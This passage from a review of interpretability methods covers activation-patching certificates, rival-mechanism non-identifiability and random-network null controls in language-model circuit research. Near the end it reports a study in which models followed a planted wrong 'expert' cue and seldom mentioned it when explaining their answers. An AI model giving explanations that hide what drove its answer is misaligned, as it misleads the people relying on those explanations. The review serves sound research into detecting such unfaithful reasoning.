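| Training run | Accuracy on IOI | Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Success rate of the best single head |
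|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 5 | 28.9% |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 2 | 86.5% |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 1 | 99.4% |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 3 | 75.4% |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 3 | 27.7% |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 3 | 23.6% |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 2 | 61.4% |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 2 | 67.3% |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 1 | 97.8% |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 2 | 88.9% |

The counts of one, two and three are exact, because He and colleagues checked each head alone in all ten runs and every pair in the runs where pairs mattered. The original run's count of five is only the size of the smallest set their search found. No pair is enough in that run, but a set of three or four might be.

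Some of these differences come from the threshold. At 0.85, seeds 1 and 9 would count as one-head circuits. But in seed 2 one head can switch the answer on almost every prompt, while in seed 5 the best head does so on fewer than a quarter. That difference doesn't depend on the threshold, and the two models are almost equally accurate.

The circuit also changes during training. From step 20,000 to the end of the original run at step 143,000, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100%, but the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest sufficient set found changed twelve times.

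Across all runs and four tasks, He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy. The size at a threshold of 0.9 changed in 66 of them, while the most influential head changed in only 21. Many of the size changes therefore probably reflect modest shifts in strength among the same heads.

Searches on these checkpoints also produced false claims that arose more naturally than those created by deliberately placing thresholds. Whenever the smallest set found had $k$ heads, He and colleagues tested the claim that $k-1$ heads are enough, which was false for every set the search had proposed. Of these 855 claims, 179 were false by at most two percentage points.

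| Method | All 855 false claims asserted | Those false by at most two points |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate, 100 prompts | 12% | 38% |
| Plug-in estimate, 2,000 prompts | 3.1% | 15% |
| Certificate, up to 20,000 trials | 0.10% | Not reported |

The certificate's error rate was at most 2.0% for any one claim. The search's own estimates, made on the same 256 prompt pairs it had used to choose the sets, would have supported 151 of the 855, or 18%. A paper that reports its search score without a fresh sample relies on the same kind of estimate.

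A false claim of "above 90%" does little harm if the true rate is 89.5%, and most plug-in errors with 2,000 prompts are about that small. They become serious when a paper uses the rate to count heads, because "one head does this" and "two heads do this" suggest different mechanisms even when the best head's success rate is 89% in one model and 91% in another.

The 1,199 true claims in the same collection required a median of 2.3 times the theoretical minimum amount of testing. The 1% that required the most testing accounted for 54% of the summed minimums, so the share of true claims left unproved shrinks slowly as the limit on testing rises. Quadrupling the limit roughly halves that share at best.

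### Live audits of seven language models

Published circuits don't come with exact tables. He and colleagues therefore ran their method on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were IOI, recalling the capital of a country, and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Sixteen combinations of model and task entered the main count. Each audit followed the same course:

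1. A search tested every head on 256 prompt pairs and built promising sets from the strongest ones.
2. A pilot estimated the success rates of the best sets on new prompt pairs, usually 4,000.
3. The experimenters wrote down each claim, up to six candidate sets with their shares, and a predicted cost, before running any live trial.
4. They ran the certificate, drawing a new prompt pair for every trial.
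5. They measured the winning set's success rate on a further 5,000 to 20,000 prompt pairs.

They registered 224 claims of the form "at most $k$ heads are enough", at seven thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98. One looked like it would take too much computation to audit. Of the other 223, they certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 live trials for each. The three uncertified claims were all about the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98. Their leading sets of heads succeeded on 98.04% to 98.10% of trials, which was too close to the threshold to certify within the limit of 200,000 trials.

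The final validation step matters because the certificate guarantees only that some candidate passes, not which one. The leading set's success rate in the validation sample was above the threshold in all 220 cases, and the lower end of a 99% interval was above it in 215.

We can infer little about circuit claims in general from the high success rate, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if its best set had beaten the threshold in the pilot by at least 0.2 percentage points. They had therefore already discarded most claims that would have failed. An ordinary test on the pilot data alone, corrected for the number of sets, would probably have settled many of the claims. The search and pilot together used 8 million interventions, about 24 times the 335,245 live trials, but each intervention took less compute because it reused saved activations.

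The predictions of how many trials each claim would need were good. Each came with a range meant to contain the actual number 80% of the time, and it did so 89% of the time. For 85% of certified claims, the actual number was within a factor of two of the predicted median. One of the worse misses was a multiple-choice claim about Qwen2.5-3B, which took 11,794 trials instead of the predicted 3,053. A laboratory could use such predictions to plan an audit, or to decide that a claim isn't worth testing at that threshold.

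Each certificate has its own 5% error level, which doesn't directly limit how many of the 220 certificates might be false. By combining the evidence from all 224 registered claims, He and colleagues bound the false discovery rate at 5.1%. The bound holds even if the audits depend on one another.

They also certified all 118 universal claims they tested, such as "no single head is enough". At a threshold of 0.9, ruling out every single head in a model took 672 to 2,560 interventions, while ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000. In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower limits met, which gives an exact circuit size. For recalling capitals, that size is two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B but three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models of the same family, although all three models are almost perfectly accurate on the task. An exact size relies on two or three certificates,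 so its chance of being wrong can be as high as 10% or 15%.

The universal results come from few prompts. For IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B, ruling out all 56,280 pairs of heads took 112,560 interventions, exactly two for each. The experimenters tried every pair of heads on the same inputs, so the whole result comes from two randomly drawn prompt pairs. The guarantee still holds, since a pair of heads that succeeded 90% of the time would have failed on both inputs with probability at most 1%. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the two inputs were fair draws from the intended population.

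### What a certified set of heads leaves open

For these circuit claims, the population is the prompts that a program generates by filling in templates, and the certificates cover success rates over those prompts. The models in the live audits were tuned for conversation, but they received the circuit prompts as plain text, without their usual chat format.

A trial can also count as a success when the model ranks some third word above both the donor prompt's answer and the base prompt's. SmolLM2-1.7B counts as 98.3% accurate on the multiple-choice prompts because it preferred the right letter to the one alternative, but that letter was its most likely next word on only 7% of them. A certificate doesn't establish that the model can do the task. The smallest SmolLM2 model chose between the two letters no better than chance, so He and colleagues left it out of their totals, but one claim about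 which of its heads were sufficient still received a certificate after 74,856 trials.

The swap replaces only the outputs of attention heads, and only at the last word of the prompt. In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, the Duplicate Token heads act earlier, where the repeated name appears. Such heads can be essential to the behaviour without ever belonging to the smallest sufficient set. "Three heads are enough" means that changing three heads' outputs at the last word redirects the answer while the rest of the network runs as usual.

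The choice of patch also affects which three heads pass. Asiaee certified high recovery for the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Among the 14 heads that He and colleagues shortlisted, the only set of three that passes their test consists of S-Inhibition heads. One of the Name Movers wasn't on the shortlist, so the exact tables don't show whether the three Name Movers would pass together.

The S-Inhibition result also shows that a certificate can be correct without explaining how the model produces its answer. Suppose the base prompt repeats "John" and the donor prompt repeats "Mary". If the heads work as Wang and colleagues describe, swapping in the donor's S-Inhibition outputs directs the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary", so they copy "John" from the base prompt and the swap succeeds. On this account, the three certified heads need not contain the answer, and the heads that copy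 it are outside the certified set.

He and colleagues guarantee their error rate under every mechanism that falsifies the claim, but in the circuit audits the claim is only about success rates. It is false when no candidate set succeeds more than 90% of the time. The claim is still true if the heads reliably pass on only a pointer, so the certificate does not rule out that rival. If the claim were instead that the heads carry the name itself, and the pointer mechanism predicted the same success rate on these prompt pairs, the information distance would be zero.

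## The view that rival mechanisms must be ruled out first

Some researchers want patching studies to first establish identification, meaning that unlimited data from the chosen interventions would single out one answer. They argue that an error rate for a mechanism claim means little if the interventions cannot distinguish the claimed mechanism from a rival, because the false-positive rate is then at least as high as the power. The strength of this argument depends on how common such rivals are and how hard it is to design patches that distinguish them from the claimed mechanism.

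### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival mechanisms in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network could do this in many ways, such as by computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

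The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits with logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

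Sampling error cannot explain this variety, because each of the 85 circuits does reproduce the network's answers. A certificate stating this would be correct for every circuit, even though at most one of them can be how the network computes XOR.

The counts overstate the variety somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count as two, and apart from added noise the network receives only four different inputs, which leaves few chances to tell one gate from another. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four gates at once, but it rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last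 few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed those layers' function perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher needs a rule for reading the algorithm's variables off the network's activations. Most studies allow only linear rules. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) dropped that restriction and proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. A flexible enough rule can then itself compute the algorithm's variable from the input and, after a swap, set the activations to whatever makes the later layers give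 the required answer. The researcher would then be attributing the rule's computation to the network.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The test case was indirect object identification (IOI), with an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights by using a complex non-linear rule.

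These perfect scores held up on new test sentences, so a confidence interval would not have raised suspicion. The scores dropped when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Any study that fits such a rule should therefore test it on new names to expose false matches.

Linear rules gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in a trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring them. Linear rules also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Ordinary activation patching is much less exposed to this problem because patching a head's whole output involves no fitted rule. When a study does fit a rule, a network with random weights is a useful control, in line with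 the "dead salmon" argument for explicit null hypotheses.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Subspace patching falls between whole-head patches and unrestricted rules. It changes an activation only along one or a few directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

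Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, from an input $x$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The experimenter patches along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The donor differs from the base by 4 in the first value and by 0 in the second, so the patch splits the difference and adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch did not change the third value, which normally carries the answer.

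Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to IOI. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find the direction in this MLP's activations that best transferred the position of the names from one sentence to another. They did the same for the residual stream, which is known to carry the position signal. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect on later computation, and patched again.

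| What the experimenters patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that should have no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that should have no effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

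Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, but patching a single direction inside it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that should not have mattered eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, as expected if the model really uses that direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They applied the same removal test to the third hidden value in the copying network, which obviously carries the signal. The patch then moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, losing 80% of its effect. So the test also rejects a direction that both sides regard as genuine. They read the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find any structure in the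 MLP. They also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

The reply shows that the removal test is unreliable as a general diagnostic. It weakens the comparison with the whole MLP less, because that comparison doesn't need the test. One direction appears to have a large effect that the component containing it does not have. Makelov and colleagues also defend the 46.7% as substantial, since three components that each removed half the logit difference would together switch the answer. They concede that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" in their copying example depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation of the hidden values would reverse the roles. In GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream.

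The two groups dispute the word "illusion", but neither believes that this MLP carries the position signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about the same switching rates, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. An experimenter could correctly certify that the patch removes more than 40% of the logit difference, but would be wrong to conclude from this that the MLP determines which name the Name Movers copy.

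### Heads that stand in for one another

Flexible rules and dormant pathways can make a part of the network look more important than it is, while backup components can make it look less important. For example, an experimenter who only removed the Name Movers would conclude that they hardly matter, because the Backup Name Movers take over.

The backup heads are just as hard to detect. If an experimenter removes one while the Name Movers are working, the output may not change, which is also the result of removing a head that plays no part in the task. The experimenter can tell a backup head from an uninvolved one by removing the Name Movers first and then the head in question, but not by repeating the original removal on more prompts.

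Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the difficulty to the quantity that activation patching estimates, which includes both the effect that passes through the patched component and interaction terms that depend on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, they found that patching either misses components whose role depends on others or exaggerates their importance. For example, if two heads are both needed to produce a logit difference of 3, removing either one reduces it by 3, so the two effects add up to 6. They considered several ways to eliminate the interaction terms, such as changing the estimator or the unit of analysis, and found that each fails in predictable circumstances.

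### States that single-head patching never reaches

Kadu and colleagues worked out exactly which rival mechanisms an experimenter can't rule out by patching two connected heads only one at a time. Suppose one number summarises each head's output, $a$ for the earlier head A and $b$ for the later head B. Suppose also that both are 0 in the clean run, and that B normally outputs half of what A does.

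If the experimenter sets A to 2, the network recomputes B as 1 and reaches the state (2, 1). Other values for A give other points on the line $b = a/2$. If the experimenter sets B to 3, A stays at 0 because it comes before B, and the state is (0, 3). Other values for B give other points on the line $a = 0$. Single-head patches can reach only the points on these two lines.

Now consider the term

$$g = a\left(b - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)$$

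The factor $a$ is zero when the experimenter patches B alone, and the factor in brackets is zero when the experimenter patches A alone. Adding $g$ to a mechanism therefore changes none of its predictions for single-head patches. If the clean values are $a_0$ and $b_0$ and the connection is $b = ma + c$, the general form of $g$ is $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$.

Take one mechanism in which the output is $a + b$, and another in which it is $a + b + g$:

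| Patch | State $(a, b)$ | Output $a + b$ | Output $a + b + g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| B alone | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| A, with B held at its clean value | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 3) | 5 | 9 |

In the first mechanism, B contributes the same amount whatever the value of A. In the second, changing A from 0 to 2 triples the effect of setting B to 3, from 3 to 9. Single-head patches cannot show which mechanism the network uses, however many are run.

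Kadu and colleagues also calculated how much such patches leave undetermined. A cubic function of $a$ and $b$ has ten coefficients. Along either line, it reduces to a cubic function of one variable, with four coefficients, and the two lines share the clean state. Single-head patches therefore fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 numbers and leave three, or 30.0%, undetermined. The undetermined share grows with the number of heads. With five heads, a cubic function has 56 coefficients, and single-head patches fix only 16 numbers, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

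Those figures hold for linear connections. If B's output depends on A's through a normalisation step, the simplest term that can hide has degree five rather than two. If it depends on A's through a softmax, the function that attention heads use to divide their attention, no polynomial term can hide. Real connections between heads usually involve both, so the exact result describes an idealised case, and whether it matters for a trained model has to be tested.

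### Weak evidence in trained models

Kadu and colleagues looked at 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each run patched the outputs of two attention layers. The recomputed values scattered around a line instead of lying exactly on it. This scatter was enough, in principle, for single-site patches to distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms, but the evidence they provided was weak.

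The evidence was often very weak, though. Kadu and colleagues measured it by calculating the mean squared gap between the predictions of two mechanisms that differ by the hidden term. In 171 of the 185 runs, the gap was more than ten times larger when the experimenter patched both sites than when they patched one. If the noise is the same, a mean squared gap one tenth the size takes roughly ten times as many patches to detect. The advantage of patching both sites was unusually large for the hidden term, exceeding 95% of the advantages for random directions in 180 runs. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts, so the counts are not estimates of how often this would happen in other models and tasks.

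A rival that is hard to detect might still be absent. To find out whether one head's effect really depends on the other, Kadu and colleagues propose the four-point contrast

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

where $Y(u, v)$ is the output when the experimenter forces A to $u$ and B to $v$, and 0 stands for a head's clean value. It compares B's effect after a change in A with B's effect before it. In the example above, with A set to 2 and B to 3, the additive mechanism gives 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0, while the mechanism with the hidden term gives 9 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 6. Ordinary single-head patching supplies only the last two of the four outputs, so the contrast costs two extra runs for each combination of values.

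On the IOI circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B, this test gave a median shift of only 2.62% in the Name Mover's effect. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates gave a consistent result, with the contrast staying below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect in all eight templates. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so the 1% criterion was looser than it sounds. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in IOI was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues describe the whole result as exploratory.

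The contrast also does not test how the S-Inhibition head changes the Name Mover's output, because the experimenter fixes that output. In Wang and colleagues' account, this influence is the main connection between the two heads. The contrast shows only that their effects are nearly additive when both outputs are fixed.

The rival mechanism turned out to be nearly absent on this pair of heads, but establishing that required a different kind of experiment, because patching single heads could not have shown it even on a larger scale. The cubic model that Kadu and colleagues fitted to the single-head patches predicted the contrast with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

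### Stating the assumptions behind a claim

Researchers who can't rule out every rival mechanism in a patching study can at least state which ones they assume away. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make causal claims to name their identification strategy, list its assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a high faithfulness score does not replace an argument that only one mechanism could produce it.

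Lin and Liu checked ten papers from four branches of interpretability. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Seven offered no test that could have falsified their claim. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so in part. The two that clearly separated them were both about the failures of existing methods, and one was by Makelov and colleagues. Lin and Liu chose the papers to span the field, and a single reader graded them all, so the numbers do not estimate how common these practices are.

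In a second audit, two independent readers graded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on identification. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which show how a paper presents its claim but not what its methods section contains. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, only modestly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, though a vague grading scheme would also produce it.

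The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the audits. A list of assumptions largely specifies which rival mechanisms a false-positive rate covers. If a paper states "we assume that the patch opens no dormant pathway," a critic knows which experiment to run, but the rival mechanism isn't ruled out until somebody runs that experiment.

### When the truth is not on the list

A researcher could list every rival mechanism they can think of and keep experimenting until only one prediction remains. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, automated this process. Their method picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the real system, and discards those whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no intervention within a set resource limit can separate the survivors. If the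 true mechanism was on the original list, every survivor correctly predicts the system's response to every intervention within that limit. This guarantee, which the researchers also call a certificate, has no error level α because it holds with certainty under its assumptions.

The method was tested on networks that look at three handwritten digits. The first digit determines whether the network looks at the left or right digit, and the network reports whether that digit is 5 or more. In the images given to the auditor, large digits are nearly red and small ones nearly green, so a network that reads colour and one that reads shape give the same answers. Changing a digit's colour or size distinguishes the two networks. The method needed an average of 13.6 such edits per image, and the certificate was correct whenever the true mechanism was among the candidates.

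In three of the networks, according to every candidate explanation, a particular internal value represented the first digit and controlled where the network looked. In fact, a separate pathway did that job, so overwriting the value changed nothing. Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed the method to patch internal values as well as edit images, but in 97% of the runs at the highest cost limit it still finished with a false certificate. The method only tries interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and they all predicted the same result for overwriting this value. Its output gave no sign of the error.

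Random checks caught many of the errors. Twenty randomly chosen interventions refuted 69% of the false certificates. If the surviving candidates mispredict a share $\rho$ of all interventions, it takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

random checks to catch the problem with probability $1 - \beta$. For a 10% share and a 95% chance of detection, that is 30 checks. An error confined to a few rare interventions would need far more.

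Khanzadeh and colleagues built the separate pathway deliberately, so the 97% is little evidence of how often ordinary networks would defeat the method. But an ordinary network could plausibly bypass the component under study, since the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small take over when the Name Movers are ablated.

### Smaller claims and richer interventions

Those who favour statistical guarantees can accept all these examples and still deny that researchers must rule out rival mechanisms before considering error rates. Their certificates mostly concern success rates. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so all the possible values are known in advance, and anything that makes "above 90%" false also makes failures more common in the data.

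The rivals also do not have to form a short list. For one small family of models with four unknown parameters, He and colleagues calculated the information distance from the true parameters to every setting that would make their claim false. Those settings form a continuous set in seven pieces. The same calculation shows whether the claim is identifiable, because it is identifiable only if the distance to the nearest piece is greater than zero. The calculation requires a precise description of the possible mechanisms, which nobody has for a claim such as "this head copies names".

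Better interventions also shrink the set of rivals, sometimes quickly. In Kadu and colleagues' idealised pair of heads, patching one head at a time leaves three of the ten cubic coefficients undetermined. Patching A while holding B at its clean value, together with patching B alone, also leaves three, but not the same three. Running both designs leaves only one undetermined. Patching both heads together, with at least four values for each, leaves none. New patches can never bring back a rival that earlier patches excluded, so evidence from different designs accumulates.

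One patching method can seem to detect more than another only because its patches are more extreme. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching at first seemed to miss a difference that single-site patching could detect. The single-site patches had pushed activations beyond the donor's value, and the joint patches had not. Once both used the same range, the number of such runs fell to 9.

Some researchers do not require a unique mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Several explanations of a network can likewise be acceptable if they only have to predict and control its behaviour. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method is designed for this purpose, and guarantees that the surviving explanations agree on a stated range of interventions without trying to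 choose between them.

How many rival mechanisms a researcher must rule out depends on what the claim is for. Someone who only wants to redirect the model's answer on the original IOI pairs can ignore whether the heads carry a name or a pointer. A researcher who has written that "these heads carry the name" has chosen one of those mechanisms and needs the reordered donor sentences to test it.

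## Which null hypothesis a mechanism claim should be tested against

A false-positive rate of 5% applies only to the situations included in the null hypothesis, so two researchers can test the same claim at the same level and rule out different possibilities. Asiaee tests against recovery below a target, He and colleagues against success rates below a threshold, and Shi and colleagues against random circuits. Researchers who prioritize identification want the null hypothesis to include every rival mechanism that could have produced the same data.

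Take the claim that three heads carry the name in the IOI task. Patching studies and their close relatives use at least five null hypotheses, and rejecting each one leaves the claim open to a different objection:

| Null hypothesis | What the experimenter compares the result with | What rejecting it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | The unpatched run | The patch changes the output | Any damage might do the same |
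| Random circuit | Random sets of components | The choice of heads matters | Many other sets may do as well |
| Randomised network | The same analysis on a network with random weights | The result depends on training | The trained heads may do a different job |
| Matched component or direction | A component of the same kind and layer, or a random direction of the same size | The effect is larger than a typical edit of that kind would have | Other non-random edits may do as well |
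| Scrambled variable | A donor with a different name, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels | The effect depends on the name | The heads may carry something that changes with the name |

The null hypothesis that scrambles the variable matches the wording of the claim most closely, but heads that carry only a pointer instead of the name would also pass this test. The pointer and the name both change with the donor's answer, so scrambling the answers removes the effect in either case.

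### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (first posted in December 2025, since revised) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

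The paper's example is BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves some information about its input words.

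The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** another sample of prompts or another random seed would have given a different result.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations, then writes that the network computes it.

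The BERT example combines the first and last of these. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparing with random networks exposes many mismatches, but neither makes an unidentifiable mechanism identifiable.

To run the comparison, the researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and computes the same score $T$ for each. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

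The numerator counts the randomised copies that score at least as well as the trained network, plus one for the trained network itself. If the trained network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the $B + 1$ networks, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the word embeddings (the network's input vectors for words)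 and survives random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later weights. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and after all the random layers the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks varied so little that the difference by the end of the network was about 25 standard deviations. A researcher who had compared the trained network only with guessing would have attributed to its layers information that was mostly in the embeddings.

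Researchers can randomise part of a network, or part of the analysis, depending on what they want to find out:

- Randomising all the weights shows whether the result needs any training.
- Keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest shows whether later layers add anything to them.
- Randomising a single block shows whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Substituting a partly trained checkpoint shows whether the result was already there earlier in training.
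- Rotating the activations at random keeps the distances between them, and shows whether the result depends on their particular directions.
- Shuffling the labels shows whether the method would find a pattern where none exists.

For ordinary head patching, a fully randomised network is a very easy null hypothesis to reject. It can't do the IOI task, so its clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same logit difference, and a patch has almost no gap to restore. Almost any set of heads that matters in the trained model would pass this test. A randomised network is a harder test for flexible fitted rules like those of Sutter and colleagues. *The Dead Salmons* describes ruling out dead salmons as a low bar.

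### A worked case with a known cause

Comparisons with random networks can't show which variable a trained component uses. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied that problem in a setting where the cause of the model's answer was known. Each multiple-choice question included the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three language models. When asked to explain the answer, two of the models mentioned the expert in under 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%.

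Eftekharizadeh tested the mechanism claim that the model uses the cue again when it writes its explanation, even if the explanation doesn't mention the cue. The study tried three kinds of evidence, each with its own control.

To test the claim that a few components produce most of the effect, the top components were compared with a random set of the same kind from the same layers. The top components had to have at least twice the effect of the random set, and the effect had to be at least twice its own spread. The ratio between the two sets was 2.42 on one group of questions but 1.85 on an independent group, where the effect was only 0.57 times its spread. The apparent concentration could have come from components that matter for writing any text.

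Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The patch moved the output measure by 0.194, and activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. In a version that also matched the length of the prompts, the difference between the two donors was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Nearly all the effect came from inserting foreign activations, whatever cue they carried. A test against zero effect would have missed this and made the result look like good evidence that the activations carried the cue.

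**A direction in the activations encodes the cue.** Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the model's activations that distinguish the possible cues. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, they accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues on questions left out of the fit. Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the activation along the direction and measured how far the explanation's next-word probabilities moved, on a scale where 1 is the shift caused by actually changing the cue.

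This last experiment had two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match how the activations vary. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure after shuffling the cue labels separately for each question. The real direction counted as specific to the cue only if the interval for its effect excluded zero and the control reproduced less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. The control's own effect also had to be close to zero on the scale above.

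In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This was larger than the effect of erasing the random direction in all three repetitions, even though erasing the random direction changed the activations about 1.9 times as much. But erasing the direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. With only the random direction as a control, the study would have reported a positive result.

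The example shows the value of a stricter null better than it tests the original claim. Even the real direction had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so the study compared one very small effect with another. Shuffling the labels separately for each question also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so the control differed from the real direction in more than the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue was "not established", since the model might use it through a pathway that none of these experiments tested.

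The other two models failed differently. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and Qwen3-8B showed an effect about 0.01% as large as that of changing the cue.

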